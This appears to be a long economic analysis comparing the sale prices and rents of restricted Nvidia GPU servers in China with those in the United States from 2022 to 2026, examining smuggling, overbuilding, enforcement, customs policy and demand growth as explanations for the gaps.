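Depending on the benchmark, the Chinese rent is anywhere from slightly above the US rent to a quarter below it. The midpoint of the one-year contracts is probably the fairest benchmark, though the Chinese source does not specify a contract length. If the 85,000 yuan includes 13 percent VAT, the rent before tax is $1.84 and the ratio of Chinese to US rent falls to 0.78. If instead a Chinese tenant loses a tenth of its hours to breakdowns without a refund, the effective rent is $2.31 and the ratio is 0.98. H100s seem to have cost about the same to rent in China as in the United States, or somewhat less, and it would take an unusual combination of errors to hide a large premium.

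The change over time is less clear. Cailian Press's sources said that rents had risen 20 to 30 percent since October, which they presented as more moderate than the 40 percent rise talked about in the market. Both figures could be right if the larger one describes American rents, since it matches SemiAnalysis's American index. Chinese rents would then have fallen a little relative to American ones. The server company's numbers suggest a much bigger rise, from a typical 50,000–60,000 yuan a month to 80,000–90,000, or about 55 percent between the midpoints. The two Chinese accounts would agree if the earlier rents left out the rack and the later ones included it, but this is a guess. A 25 percent rise on 55,000 yuan gives about 69,000, which would leave 16,000 yuan a month for the rack.

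### From a server's price to its rent

For a server to be worth buying, its yearly rent has to cover four things: interest on the money tied up in it, the expected fall in its value over the year, compensation for risk, and running costs. Written as a formula,

R = P × (i + d + k) + C

where R is the yearly rent, P the price of the server, i the interest rate, d the expected yearly fall in value as a share of the price, k the allowance for risk and C the running costs. A landlord who expects the machine to stand empty part of the time divides R by the share of the year in which it earns rent.

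Reuters reported that a B300 server in China cost about 7 million yuan in April 2026, and that the highest one-year rents were 190,000 yuan a month. That rent converts to 32.5 yuan, or $4.65, per GPU-hour. At that rent, an owner would recover the purchase price in 37 months (7,000,000 / 190,000), before interest and running costs.

If running costs are $30,000 a year, or 210,000 yuan, the yearly rent of 2.28 million yuan leaves 2.07 million, about 30 percent of the server's price, to cover i, d and k. If interest and risk take 15 percent, the other 15 percent has to cover the yearly fall in value, so the server must last almost seven years or resell for a good price. The 15 percent for interest and risk is in line with SemiAnalysis's report that long contracts usually earn American neoclouds a yearly return in the teens, but it is probably low for a landlord with a smuggled server.

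If landlords expected a fall of 25 percent a year instead, they would need about 251,000 yuan a month, or $6.14 per GPU-hour. On the same assumptions, the American server at $550,000 would have to rent for $3.57. A sale-price ratio of 1.82 should therefore lead to a rent ratio of about 1.72, slightly lower because of running costs.

The actual rent gap was probably smaller. SemiAnalysis published no American B300 rent for April, but its composite for the weaker B200 was $3.68, which gives a ratio of 1.26. A B300 rents for more than a B200, perhaps 14 percent more, which would lower the ratio to 1.11. But one-year contracts cost less than the composite suggests. If the discount for the B200 was the same as for the H100 in March, that correction alone would raise the ratio from 1.26 to 1.50. Both corrections together give 1.32. These estimates are rough, and the 190,000 yuan was the top of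 the range, but all of them are well below the sale-price ratio of 1.82.

### The rent that a $3 million server would need

By October 2026 the price of a B300 server in China had reached $2.8 million, against about $600,000 abroad, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. At a rounded price of $3 million, an owner who rented out all eight GPUs without interruption would have to charge $14.27 per GPU-hour to recover the purchase price in three years (8 × 26,280 = 210,240 GPU-hours). Running costs would add about $0.40 per GPU-hour. If the server were idle a fifth of the time, recovering the purchase price alone would require $17.84 per GPU-hour. The $14.27 rate equals about 556,000 yuan a month for the whole server, almost three times the highest rent that Reuters reported in April.

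No outlet appears to have published a monthly rent for a B300 server in China that autumn. The closest available evidence is financing documents that Bloomberg found in a Chinese lending database. They describe a contract under which Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, rented 32 B300 servers from a Beijing firm called Lingmeixin in August. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin.

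Press accounts of the documents differ on whether 432 million yuan, or 13.5 million per server, is the value of the rental or of the servers. Stan calls it the value of the rental, while HK01's *黃仁勳出軌丨諜影重重下 月之暗面被指內地租用Nvidia頂級AI晶片* and The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* call it the value of the servers. The second reading is more likely, because Bloomberg put the figure about 350 percent above the American rate, which implies an American price of some $450,000, roughly that of a server. HK01 adds that Lingmeixin pledged 345.6 million yuan of income from the service contract as security for a loan. That is 10.8 million yuan per server, but the article does not give the number of years it covers. The table shows what it would mean for three possible terms, at 6.67 yuan to the dollar.

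| Length of contract | Yuan per server per month | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 450,000 | 11.56 |
| Three years | 300,000 | 7.71 |
| Five years | 180,000 | 4.62 |

The contract would have to last only about 20 months to reach $14. Whatever its length, the pledged income is less than the servers' stated value, so Lingmeixin would lose money unless each server were still worth at least 2.7 million yuan at the end. The pledged 345.6 million yuan is exactly 80 percent of the stated value of 432 million. Someone may have calculated one number from the other, in which case the pledged sum might not be the full rent.

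Other long contracts from that autumn are cheaper, though none is known to involve B300s. The H200 servers at 132,000 yuan a month were on a five-year lease and cost $3.39 per GPU-hour. Yicai's *行云科技：签订2.99亿元算力服务合同* (2026) reports a five-year contract for 32 GPU servers at 298.56 million yuan including tax, or 155,500 yuan a month per server. That is $3.99 per GPU-hour for an unnamed chip that the lessor says it bought through compliant channels.

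EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave a higher figure, an "implied" B300 rent of $10.85 per GPU-hour in late November, without naming the index or the market. At that rate, rent would cover the price of a $600,000 server in under ten months. The figure probably reflects scarce short-term capacity rather than one-year contracts, and it is weak evidence about rents in China.

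Nothing confirms that Chinese tenants paid $14. The more plausible readings of the Moonshot contract suggest that long-term rents were well below the level needed to recover the price of a $2.8 million server in three years.

### Why the two gaps differ

A server's price depends on all the rent it can earn in the future, while a rent covers only the period of the contract. Ignoring interest, a server that will earn 2 million yuan in each of three years and then be worthless is worth 6 million yuan today. If buyers come to believe that tighter controls will double rents from the second year, it is worth 10 million today, though this year's rent has not changed. The gap in sale prices between markets therefore partly reflects what buyers expect of future policy.

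Hoarding can also widen the gap between hardware prices and rents. In September 2026 a batch of 200 RTX 5090 gaming cards in south China was on offer at 47,100 yuan each, up from 42,000 early that month, while rents for servers built on them stayed at 13,500 to 16,000 yuan a month. Shanghai Metals Market's *910B4 64 units 15,500 South China 5090 up 12%* linked the price rise to stockpiling and noted that the gap was widening.

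Resale value can also rise, which makes d negative in the formula. TrendForce cites an H200 system that its owner bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025. More than a year later it was worth 3 million yuan, a gain of 22 percent. With interest and risk at 15 percent, an owner who had foreseen that gain could have charged less than the running costs and still made a profit. Few could have foreseen it, but owners who expect shortages to last can accept a low rent. In that case, a small rent gap is a sign of expected scarcity, even though it would seem to suggest that supply is ample.

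Older stock also holds rents down. At a rent of 190,000 yuan a month, a landlord who bought a B300 server for 4 million yuan in late 2025 recovers the money in 21 months, while one who paid 7 million in April 2026 needs 37. In principle the first landlord should charge as much as the second, because they could sell the server for 7 million instead of renting it out. But selling may be difficult if the server is under contract to a tenant or a bank holds it as security, as with Lingmeixin's loan. Landlords who bought at lower prices can then undercut newcomers for as long as their stock lasts. This may partly explain why H100s, many of which have been in China for years, rent there without a visible premium.

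Documentation requirements can split the market further. Shanghai Metals Market reported that in October 2026 a large Chinese cloud company that was adding rented servers demanded a customs declaration and proof of ownership for each one. A smuggled server presumably has no valid declaration, so its owner has to find tenants who don't require one and may have to accept a lower rent. The company also insisted on signing directly with the owner, which cuts out intermediaries who typically add 1,000 yuan a month per server.

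Subsidies can push the measured rent in either direction, depending on who receives them. If a local government paid a fifth of the rent on a server that rents for 190,000 yuan a month, the tenant would report paying 152,000 and the landlord would report receiving 190,000. Cheap credit for landlords lowers the rent itself. Cutting the interest rate by three percentage points on a 7-million-yuan server saves the landlord 210,000 yuan a year, or 9 percent of a year's rent at the April rate. Both subsidies would change the rent gap, though neither affects how hard it is to smuggle a server.

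## How did prices in China compare with American prices from 2022 to 2025?

In September 2022, a few weeks before the October rule, the US government ordered Nvidia to stop exporting the A100 and H100 to mainland China and Hong Kong. Within a year, small buyers in Shenzhen were paying about twice the usual price for an A100. By late 2024, the premiums on hardware were much smaller, and some restricted GPUs cost less to rent in China than in the United States. In 2025, a new premium appeared on Blackwell servers.

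### The first premiums, 2023

The reporting from 2023 covers sale prices, not rents. The Reuters investigation *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Ye, Kirton and Lin, 2023) found two sellers in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market who offered small numbers of A100s at $20,000 each, double the usual price. A startup in Hong Kong was quoted HK$150,000 ($19,150) per card, without warranty or support. Ten sellers said they could easily get a few A100s, but only one could get an H100, which had been on the market since March.

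A gap of 2 is probably somewhat too high. The buyers were mostly app developers, startups, researchers and gamers who wanted a handful of cards, and an American buying two or three from a dealer would presumably also have paid more than a large customer. Some sellers also warned that refurbished chips were being passed off as A100s.

Big companies such as Tencent and Alibaba were buying a legal alternative, the slowed-down A800 and H800 that Nvidia made for China. But in mid-2023 the price of an A800 card rose from about 90,000 yuan to nearly 110,000 in two weeks on a rumor that Washington would ban it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's A800 Compute GPU Price Jumps 20% on Export Fears*. The ban came in October, so anyone comparing prices that summer would have attributed the increase to a control that did not yet exist.

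After the October rule, a server with eight H100s sold for as much as 3.2 million yuan, or about $450,000. By September 2024 the price had fallen to 2.5 million yuan, about $350,000. In July 2024, Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024) reported that sellers were offering eight-chip servers for around $300,000, but it did not name the chip.

Supply and demand both help to explain the fall. According to a late-2023 analysis cited by Epoch AI, the volume of smuggling was fairly low, but newspapers found widespread smuggling in 2024. On the demand side, Charlie Chai, a Shanghai analyst, told Reuters in 2023 that premiums could collapse once many of the Chinese AI startups buying the chips left the market. Many startups did leave, and hardware premiums shrank but did not disappear.

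### Cheaper rents in 2024

Four small Chinese cloud companies were charging local tech firms about $6 an hour for a basic server with eight A100s, or about $0.75 per GPU-hour, according to a September 2024 Financial Times article by Ryan McMorrow and Eleanor Olcott, reproduced in Low's *Nvidia's AI Chips Are Cheaper In China Than the US* (2024). Small American clouds charged about $10 for the same setup, or about $1.25 per GPU-hour, so the rent gap (the Chinese price divided by the American price) was 0.6.

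Alibaba and ByteDance charged two to four times as much as the small Chinese clouds, or $12 to $24 an hour, while Amazon's cloud charged $15 to $32. According to the article, the two Chinese companies' prices were comparable to Amazon's after discounts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China* interprets this as meaning that the multiple of two to four applies before discounts. That reading fits the numbers badly, because $12 to $24 is already a little below Amazon's range and a discount would lower it further.

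The same reporters found that hardware still cost more in China. Sellers in Huaqiangbei quoted $23,000 to $30,000 for an H100 card, and online sellers quoted $31,000 to $33,000. Nvidia charged its customers $20,000 to $23,000 after a recent price cut. At the midpoints of these ranges, the Chinese prices were 1.23 and 1.49 times Nvidia's, though a buyer of one card would pay more than Nvidia's price anywhere.

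H100 rents followed a similar course. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic* reports that the Chinese market rate was 120,000 to 180,000 yuan a month in early 2024 and about 75,000 yuan about ten months later. The article gives these as rents per card, but they must be for a server of eight, because 75,000 yuan for one card would be more than $14 an hour. If so, the rent fell from $2.88–$4.32 per GPU-hour to $1.80.

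SemiAnalysis puts the American rent for an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.50 to $3.10 an hour in the first quarter of 2024 and $1.90 to $2.10 in the last. If the Chinese rents were also for long contracts, as was then typical, the ratio of Chinese to American rents fell from about 1.3 to about 0.9 within the year.

### Explanations for the discount

People in the industry told the Financial Times that the low rents were a sign of plentiful smuggled chips. Easy smuggling is a good explanation of why the premiums of 2023 shrank, but it doesn't explain well why rents were lower than in the United States. Smuggling can bring the Chinese price down toward the American price but can't easily take it lower, because nobody will keep paying the American price plus the cost of evasion for servers that rent at 60 percent of the American rate. If smuggling were the whole explanation, there would be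 a small premium in rents, like the one in hardware prices.

The boss of a small Chinese cloud told the reporters that prices were also lower in China because "engineers are cheap, power is cheap, and competition is fierce." Power explains little of the difference. An eight-GPU A100 server draws at most about 6.5 kilowatts, and a reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article put average electricity prices at 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 12.5 cents in the United States. At those prices, a Chinese cloud saves about 24 cents an hour on electricity, while the price difference is $4 an hour. Even free electricity would account for only about 80 cents of it. Wages may matter more, but no one has published a figure for them.

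The remaining explanation is competition, which was fierce because China had built too much computing capacity. If overbuilding caused the discount, rental prices should have fallen faster in China than elsewhere, and many machines should have sat idle.

Rents fell faster in China than in the United States. Between early and late 2024 the Chinese H100 rent fell by about half, while the American one-year rent fell by 29 percent. An industry veteran told KrASIA that rents for typical computing chips fall by about 80 percent over five years, which at a steady rate is 24 percent in ten months. The American decline was close to this normal aging, and the Chinese decline was about twice the normal rate. The West also had some excess supply. Willison (2024) summarizes an essay by Eugene Cheah, founder of the AI hosting company Featherless, who wrote that H100 rents had dropped from $8 an hour to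 $2 because companies were reselling capacity they had reserved, more companies were adapting open models, and fewer new model developers were being founded.

The evidence of idle machines comes mainly from an investigation by Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarizes it. By 2024 Chinese companies and local governments had announced more than 500 AI data centers and finished at least 150. Most of them planned to rent out GPUs for training models. Of more than 140 companies registered in 2024 to build large models, only about a tenth were still active at the end of the year. Chinese news outlets reported that up to 80 percent of the newly built computing resources were unused. (KrASIA counts 13,000 new "intelligent computing centers" in two years, which can't be the same kind of facility.)

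Chen also blames DeepSeek, whose R1 model he says persuaded smaller companies to give up training their own. But R1 came out in January 2025, so it cannot explain a discount that reporters had found four months earlier. The glut had already begun. KrASIA's sources said in late 2024 that Chinese companies had hoarded H100s, that demand for training had fallen by the time many of the chips arrived, and that other uses had not grown enough to make up for the drop. Providers that used to insist on annual contracts for several machines were letting customers rent a few cards for a few hours.

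An H100 data center could take more than five years to break even, one source told KrASIA. A server bought for 2.5 million yuan and rented out at 75,000 yuan a month would recover its purchase price in 33 months if it were always rented and cost nothing to run. The longer estimate makes sense only if running costs were high or the machines sat idle much of the time.

Subsidies helped create the glut. According to AIwire, many investors knew little about AI and wanted government subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans. This support funded more data centers, which pushed rents down. Local governments also subsidized demand. TechPowerUp, citing the Financial Times, reports that they offered AI startups "computing" vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000. At $6 an hour, the smaller voucher would rent one A100 server for two years and eight months, which is substantial for a startup but would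 use little of the capacity of a data center with hundreds of servers.

Vouchers seem unlikely to explain the $6 rate. They could do so only if customers had reported what they paid after using them, but cloud companies were among those who gave the figure. If the market rate was $10, the voucher would also have had to cover 40 percent of it. The vouchers are also a sign that cheap computing power did not reach everyone. Officials introduced them because startups were short of chips, at a time when Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were keeping more of their servers for their own use. The large clouds' reluctance to rent out servers may be part of the reason they charged so much more than the small ones, along with the fear of smuggled chips that one startup founder described to the Financial Times.

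Poorer service would lower prices at small clouds but have little or no effect at large ones. The data roughly fit this pattern, with Chinese prices at 0.6 times American prices for small clouds and about 0.8 times Amazon's for Alibaba and ByteDance. A small cloud with gray-market machines gets no support from Nvidia, and the Financial Times' $6 was for a bare configuration. But breakdowns alone could not explain the difference, because a tenant paying $6 an hour would have to lose 40 percent of its hours, without a refund, before each working hour cost $10. The size of the service discount is therefore hard to estimate.

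The A100 was four years old by 2024, but old chips lose value everywhere. Age can explain a lower price in China only if A100s were more plentiful there, relative to demand, and hard to move to where they would earn more. Both were probably true in China, where companies had stockpiled A100s before the ban. The discount should then be larger on the A100 than on the H100. The ratios of Chinese to American prices, 0.6 for the A100 and about 0.9 for the H100, fit this, though the first is for hourly rental and the second most likely for long contracts.

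Overbuilding has the most evidence behind it, and it would have hit old chips hardest because training customers leave them first.

### The H20 ban and the price of a B200, 2025

Rents were still low in early 2025. In March, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) of SemiAnalysis described GPU rentals as a buyers' market, especially for chips of the H100's generation. But Chinese demand for the H20 was strong because companies were racing to offer services based on DeepSeek's models. When the US government blocked H20 sales in April, those companies lost the best chip they could buy legally.

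The Financial Times reported in July that more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the tightening. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* says the newspaper relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals. These sources are better evidence than sellers' quotes in a market hall. Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of any diversion.

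The B200 was both the most sought-after and the most widely available chip, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. Distributors began selling it in May. One company in Anhui province, founded that February, and its affiliates sold nearly $400 million of servers. The buyers were mostly independent data-center operators and smaller firms, as the leading technology companies stayed away.

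Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China* reports that a server with eight B200s cost more than 4 million yuan (about $560,000) in mid-May and 3 to 3.5 million by July, still about 50 percent above the American price. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* converts the July range to $420,000–$490,000. These figures imply an American price of around $300,000. If that was also the American price in May, the Chinese price fell from at least 1.8 times the American price to about 1.5 times in about two months.

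Over those months, more servers arrived, and the expected return of the H20 in July drew some buyers away. Each would lower the price, but without weekly prices no one can tell how much each contributed to the fall. The April ban's effect on the premium is also unknown, because the B200 had no established Chinese price before the ban.

By late 2025 a server with eight of the newer B300s cost about 4 million yuan in China and about $500,000 in the United States, according to the Reuters sources in The Standard. The Chinese price was therefore about 1.1 times the American price. If it included 13 percent VAT, as ordinary Chinese quotes often do, there was no premium. It is odd that a better chip carried a much smaller premium than the B200 did in July. Smuggling may have become cheaper, or the July comparison may have used too low an American price. If an American B200 server cost $400,000,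 the Chinese price in July would have been 1.14 times the American price.

The table collects the comparisons. Where sources give ranges, the gap is the ratio of the midpoints.

| Date | Chip and unit | Chinese price | American price | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100 card, sale | $20,000 | About $10,000 | 2.0 | Ye and colleagues |
| Early 2024 | H100, rent per GPU-hour | $2.88–4.32 | $2.50–3.10 | 1.3 | KrASIA, SemiAnalysis |
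| September 2024 | H100 card, sale in Shenzhen | $23,000–30,000 | $20,000–23,000 | 1.2 | Low |
| September 2024 | H100 card, sale online | $31,000–33,000 | $20,000–23,000 | 1.5 | Low |
| September 2024 | Eight-A100 server, hourly rent, small clouds | $6 | $10 | 0.6 | Low |
| September 2024 | Eight-A100 server, hourly rent, large clouds | $12–24 | $15–32 | 0.8 | Low |
| Late 2024 | H100, rent per GPU-hour | $1.80 | $1.90–2.10 | 0.9 | KrASIA, SemiAnalysis |
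| Mid-May 2025 | Eight-B200 server, sale | Over $560,000 | About $300,000 (implied) | Over 1.8 | Notebookcheck |
| July 2025 | Eight-B200 server, sale | $420,000–490,000 | About $300,000 (implied) | 1.5 | DIGITIMES |
| Late 2025 | Eight-B300 server, sale | About $560,000 | About $500,000 | 1.1 | The Standard |

### Old chips at a discount, new ones at a premium

Every sale price in the table is at a premium, but the only rents at a premium are from early 2024. The dates alone don't explain the difference, because in September 2024 the same reporters found A100 rents 40 percent below the American level and H100 cards selling above Nvidia's price.

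The difference comes from the cost of smuggling. When B200s went on sale in May 2025, China had hardly any, so each server sold there had to come from abroad, and its price had to cover the cost of getting it there. An A100 server that had been in a Chinese data center for three years involved no such cost. Its owner had already paid for it and would rent it out for anything above the cost of running it. If running it cost $15,000 a year, the rent for the whole server could fall to about $1.70 an hour before it made sense to switch it off.

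Owners in China could not easily sell such machines abroad, particularly without proper papers, so rents there could stay below the American level. The controls raise the price of new chips in China, but they can also lower the rent of old chips by keeping them in the country.

The H100 was in between, because smugglers were still bringing it in but China already had more than tenants wanted. On the assumptions used earlier for the B300 (15 percent a year for interest and risk, a 25 percent yearly fall in value and running costs of 210,000 yuan a year), someone who paid 2.5 million yuan for an H100 server in September 2024 needed a rent of about 101,000 yuan a month. The market rate was falling toward 75,000. Buying a server to rent out made sense only for someone who had subsidized financing or expected rents to recover, and a firm that could do its work on a rented server had little reason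 to buy. Those still paying a premium presumably needed a machine of their own.

A100 owners fared worst. In mid-2023, eight A100 cards cost about $160,000 in Shenzhen. By late 2025, a complete server with eight of them sold for roughly 200,000 yuan ($28,000), judging by prices in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

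## How far did enforcement drive the price rise of 2026?

An A100 server that sold for about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 cost as much as 600,000 by June 2026. The price of a B300 server doubled over the same months, and by late November it was about 22 million yuan, more than five times its level a year before. Enforcement may explain part of the rise, since American prosecutors and Nvidia were both closing off the gray market at the time. But GPUs also became scarcer in the United States, and Chinese AI companies needed far more computing power than a year earlier.

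### Five prices for one server

Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard, reported a price of 4 million yuan for late 2025 and 7 million for April 2026. In June the Financial Times interviewed several Chinese chip traders and put the price above 8 million. OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market* reproduces the opening of that article. The Financial Times later reported $2.8 million for October, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

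The last figure comes from three resellers who spoke to the South China Morning Post. They said the price had held at about 22 million yuan for some weeks, up from about 15 million a few months earlier, according to a financial blog post that the website Freedom Bunker republished.

| Date | Chinese price | In dollars | American price in the same report | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $560,000 | $500,000 | 1.1 | The Standard |
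| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | $1.0 million | $550,000 | 1.8 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan | $1.18 million | About $400,000 | 2.9 | OODA Loop |
| October 2026 | About 18.7 million yuan | $2.8 million | About $600,000 (international) | 4.7 | Udinmwen |
| Late November 2026 | About 22 million yuan | $3.3 million | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.7–4.3 | Freedom Bunker |

The conversions use exchange rates inferred from press reports at each date, which fell from about 7.1 yuan per dollar in late 2025 to 6.67 in November 2026.

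The Chinese prices are fairly consistent. The October price of $2.8 million comes to 18.7 million yuan, between the resellers' two figures. In late November, traders advertised B300 servers for $3 million to $3.4 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*, which relays a New York Post report. The Post could not verify the offers, and people in the trade warned that many of the sellers might be middlemen or scammers.

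The reported American prices are inconsistent. The Financial Times' $400,000 in June is well below what Reuters reported two months earlier, and the Post's $550,000 in November is far below the listings that the South China Morning Post used. The gap therefore probably seemed to narrow from October to November because the American price used for comparison changed, not because the market did.

Prices rose fastest between June and October, when the B300 server went from a little over 8 million yuan to almost 19 million. Between April and June the increase had been only about 15 percent.

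### The crackdown and the customs freeze

Traders told the Financial Times that US authorities had stepped up their investigations at the end of 2025, and that supply chains had suffered badly since. *美管制難擋中企強勁需求 輝達AI晶片黑市價翻倍*, on the Taiwanese news site UDN, gives the fullest account of their comments. Several later events could each have pushed the price up.

- **March 2026:** The US Justice Department charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and others with conspiring to smuggle American-made AI servers to China by way of Taiwan and Southeast Asia. Prosecutors valued the technology at $2.5 billion or more.
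- **After March:** Taiwan and Malaysia opened smuggling investigations of their own, which dried up routes that traders had relied on. Freedom Bunker also mentions a raid on Nvidia's Taipei office in July.
- **April 2026:** The dispute between Washington and Beijing over the conditions of sale was still holding up the H200.
- **By June 2026:** Chinese customs officers had orders to stop H200s at the border, according to the traders. A month earlier the Financial Times had reported that China had also banned imports of a gaming chip that Nvidia made specially for the Chinese market.
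- **July 2026:** Nvidia removed more than half of its approved Asian customers by creating an internal white list, as Wang (2026), in *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half*, reported on July 14. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia builds a white list*, adds that the company toughened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan.

The Supermicro case was large compared with the whole trade. At $500,000 a server, $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 servers containing 40,000 GPUs. Even if each counted as only one H100, they would make up 2.5 to 14 percent of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China through 2025. If the allegations are right, the arrests removed an important supplier. They probably also frightened others. One trader who supplies large data centers told the Financial Times that the loophole had shrunk and dealing in these chips was becoming riskier for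 middlemen as prices rose.

The customs freeze is a different kind of cause because China's own government kept the chips out. The traders said it did so to help domestic chipmakers. Months after Washington approved the exports, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to Chinese companies. The traders said the H200 had been relatively plentiful in China before the freeze, and that the shortage grew worse without it. Some still arrived informally, but one trader said nobody dared to bring them in on a large scale because Chinese rules are much harder to defy than American ones.

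If H200s had come in freely, many companies would presumably have bought them instead of bidding for B300s. Some of the premium on the B300 is therefore due to Chinese industrial policy, and attributing all of it to US enforcement would overstate what the United States achieved. The share due to Beijing cannot be determined from these prices. The two governments' policies also interact, because the freeze would have raised the B300's price much less if smuggled B300s had been easy to get.

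The order of events gives some support to the enforcement explanation. The four people Reuters interviewed said that the B300's price had been climbing since early in the year but rose sharply once the gray market came under pressure. Semafor and The Next Web (2026) published the same explanation that day, but both were relaying Reuters, so they add no independent evidence. Nvidia's white list came after the June price, so it cannot have caused any of the rise up to then, but it did come at the start of the steepest part of the rise.

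### Removing the American rise

Some causes raised prices everywhere. The B300 needs a lot of memory, for example, and memory was short in 2026. AI companies outside China were also competing for GPUs. Causes like these should have raised the American price too, so it can serve as a control. The fourth column below shows what the Chinese price would have been if it had risen only in proportion to the American price since late 2025. Any rise beyond that needs an explanation specific to China.

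| Date | Chinese rise since late 2025 | American rise | Chinese price if it had only kept pace | Share of the Chinese rise left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 79% | 10% | $616,000 | 87% |
| June 2026 | 111% | 10% | $616,000 | 91% |
| October 2026 | 400% | 20% | $672,000 | 95% |
| Late November 2026, lowest American listing | 489% | 54% | $862,000 | 89% |
| Late November 2026, highest American listing | 489% | 140% | $1.34 million | 71% |

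The June row uses Reuters' April price for the United States, because the Financial Times' figure of $400,000 would imply that B300 servers became cheaper there during a shortage.

On this comparison, American price growth explains little of the price rise in China. But American server prices probably understate how scarce GPUs had become in the United States. A customer with an order from an authorized dealer pays close to the list price and, in a shortage, waits longer for delivery. Rents respond faster to a shortage. SemiAnalysis's index of American one-year rents for the H100 rose by nearly 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, while the price of a B300 server rose by 10 percent.

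If the Chinese server price had risen at the same rate as American rents, it would have reached about $774,000 by April, leaving about half of the actual increase unexplained.

American rents kept rising after that. The tracker Liquid Compute put the rent of a B300 in the United States at $7.72 per GPU-hour in October 2026, up from roughly $4.20 in April, assuming a B300 then rented for 14 percent more than SemiAnalysis's price for the B200. Combined with the earlier increase for the H100, this puts American rents at about 2.5 times their level a year before, which would leave 61 percent of the Chinese price rise up to October unexplained by the American increase.

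That calculation combines two chips, two trackers and different kinds of contract, so it could be far off. It probably also overcorrects, because a jump in this year's rent that people expect to fade should raise a server's price by a smaller percentage than the rent. The true figure is probably between 61 and 95 percent for October and between about 50 and 87 percent for April.

The size of the rise also depends on the starting point. In July 2025 a server with eight B200s cost about 50 percent more in China than in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware. At the end of that year the gap for the newer B300 was about 12 percent. If a Chinese price 1.5 times the American one was normal for a new chip, the ratio of 1.8 in April 2026 was only a fifth above normal, and much of the rise up to then was a recovery from an unusually low price. October's ratio of 4.7 would still be about three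 times the normal one.

### Demand inside China

The American comparison cannot control for causes that operated only in China, such as the sharp growth in demand from Chinese AI companies that winter. According to a Morgan Stanley note cited in The Standard's story, Chinese models' share of the world's use of tokens, the units of text that AI models process, rose from 5 percent in March 2025 to 32 percent in March 2026. (The article calls this a near tripling, but the increase is more than sixfold.) The AI companies MiniMax and Zhipu, and Alibaba's Qwen models, each reported six to seven times as many tokens in February and March as in December.

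Computing needs grow more slowly than the number of tokens because companies also find ways to process each token with less computing. Still, a company with six times the traffic will want many more servers, and the B300 is among the best chips for this work.

The American figures already reflect some of this demand, because Chinese companies that rent GPUs abroad raise rents worldwide. The comparison leaves out only the demand for machines inside China.

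A crackdown on supply, higher demand, or both could have caused the price rise. If a 1 percent rise in price cuts the number of servers bought by 1 percent, the price is proportional to demand divided by supply. Adjusted for the rise in American prices, the Chinese price in April was 1.62 times its late-2025 level. Under that assumption, a 38 percent fall in supply would produce this increase, as would a 62 percent rise in demand, or a 20 percent fall in supply combined with a 30 percent rise in demand.

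By October the multiple was about 4.2. Halving the supply and doubling the demand would raise the price fourfold. Halving the supply alone would have the same effect if buyers responded half as strongly to price. Nobody knows how many servers arrived in either period or how strongly buyers respond, so the price is not enough to distinguish these cases.

The price of the A100 does not show how far enforcement drove the rise either. Traders said A100 servers sold almost as soon as they appeared, because companies had no choice but to buy old stock. Most of the A100s for sale in China had probably been there for years, so their price could triple without any change in the cost of smuggling them. Buyers who could not get a B300 or an H200 moved down to the next chip, and they would have done so whether a crackdown or their own growing needs had caused the shortage.

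The tripling may also be partly a correction. At the average rent of 39,000 yuan a month that Shanghai Metals Market reported for October 2026, a server bought for 600,000 yuan pays for itself in about 15 months, before running costs. One bought for 200,000 yuan would take just over five. Sellers in late 2025 seem to have treated the A100 as nearly worthless, perhaps because they remembered the glut. Companies then found that it could still answer users' queries.

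Prices of other hardware rose steeply too. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that start-ups use to run language models, went from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000 in June. It is also on the US control list, and its 96 gigabytes of memory make it attractive to small AI companies, as Thubron notes. A crackdown, a memory shortage or a rush to deploy models would each raise the price of a card like this.

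Domestic chips could have relieved the pressure. In March, Huawei launched the Ascend 950PR, a chip for running models, and by the end of April some of China's biggest companies were rushing to buy Huawei chips. But Huawei could not yet make many, and its software trailed Nvidia's. One seller told the Financial Times that many customers had cut back their orders because the price of everything had soared, which suggests that demand responds to price, at least among smaller firms.

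The Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore interpreted the June prices as a sign that evading the controls had become harder and that demand remained strong. That seems right, but it doesn't show which mattered more.

### Rents rose much less than server prices

The Financial Times also compared what the main cloud companies and GPU-rental platforms charged in China and the United States in June 2026. Chinese rents were no longer lower, as they had been in 2024, but about the same as American ones, and some platforms charged a little more than their American counterparts for Blackwell chips. The published accounts of the survey give no rents, sample size or contract lengths, so they show the direction of the change but not its size. Even so, the difference in rents was small compared with the difference in sale prices, which were at least twice as high in China that month.

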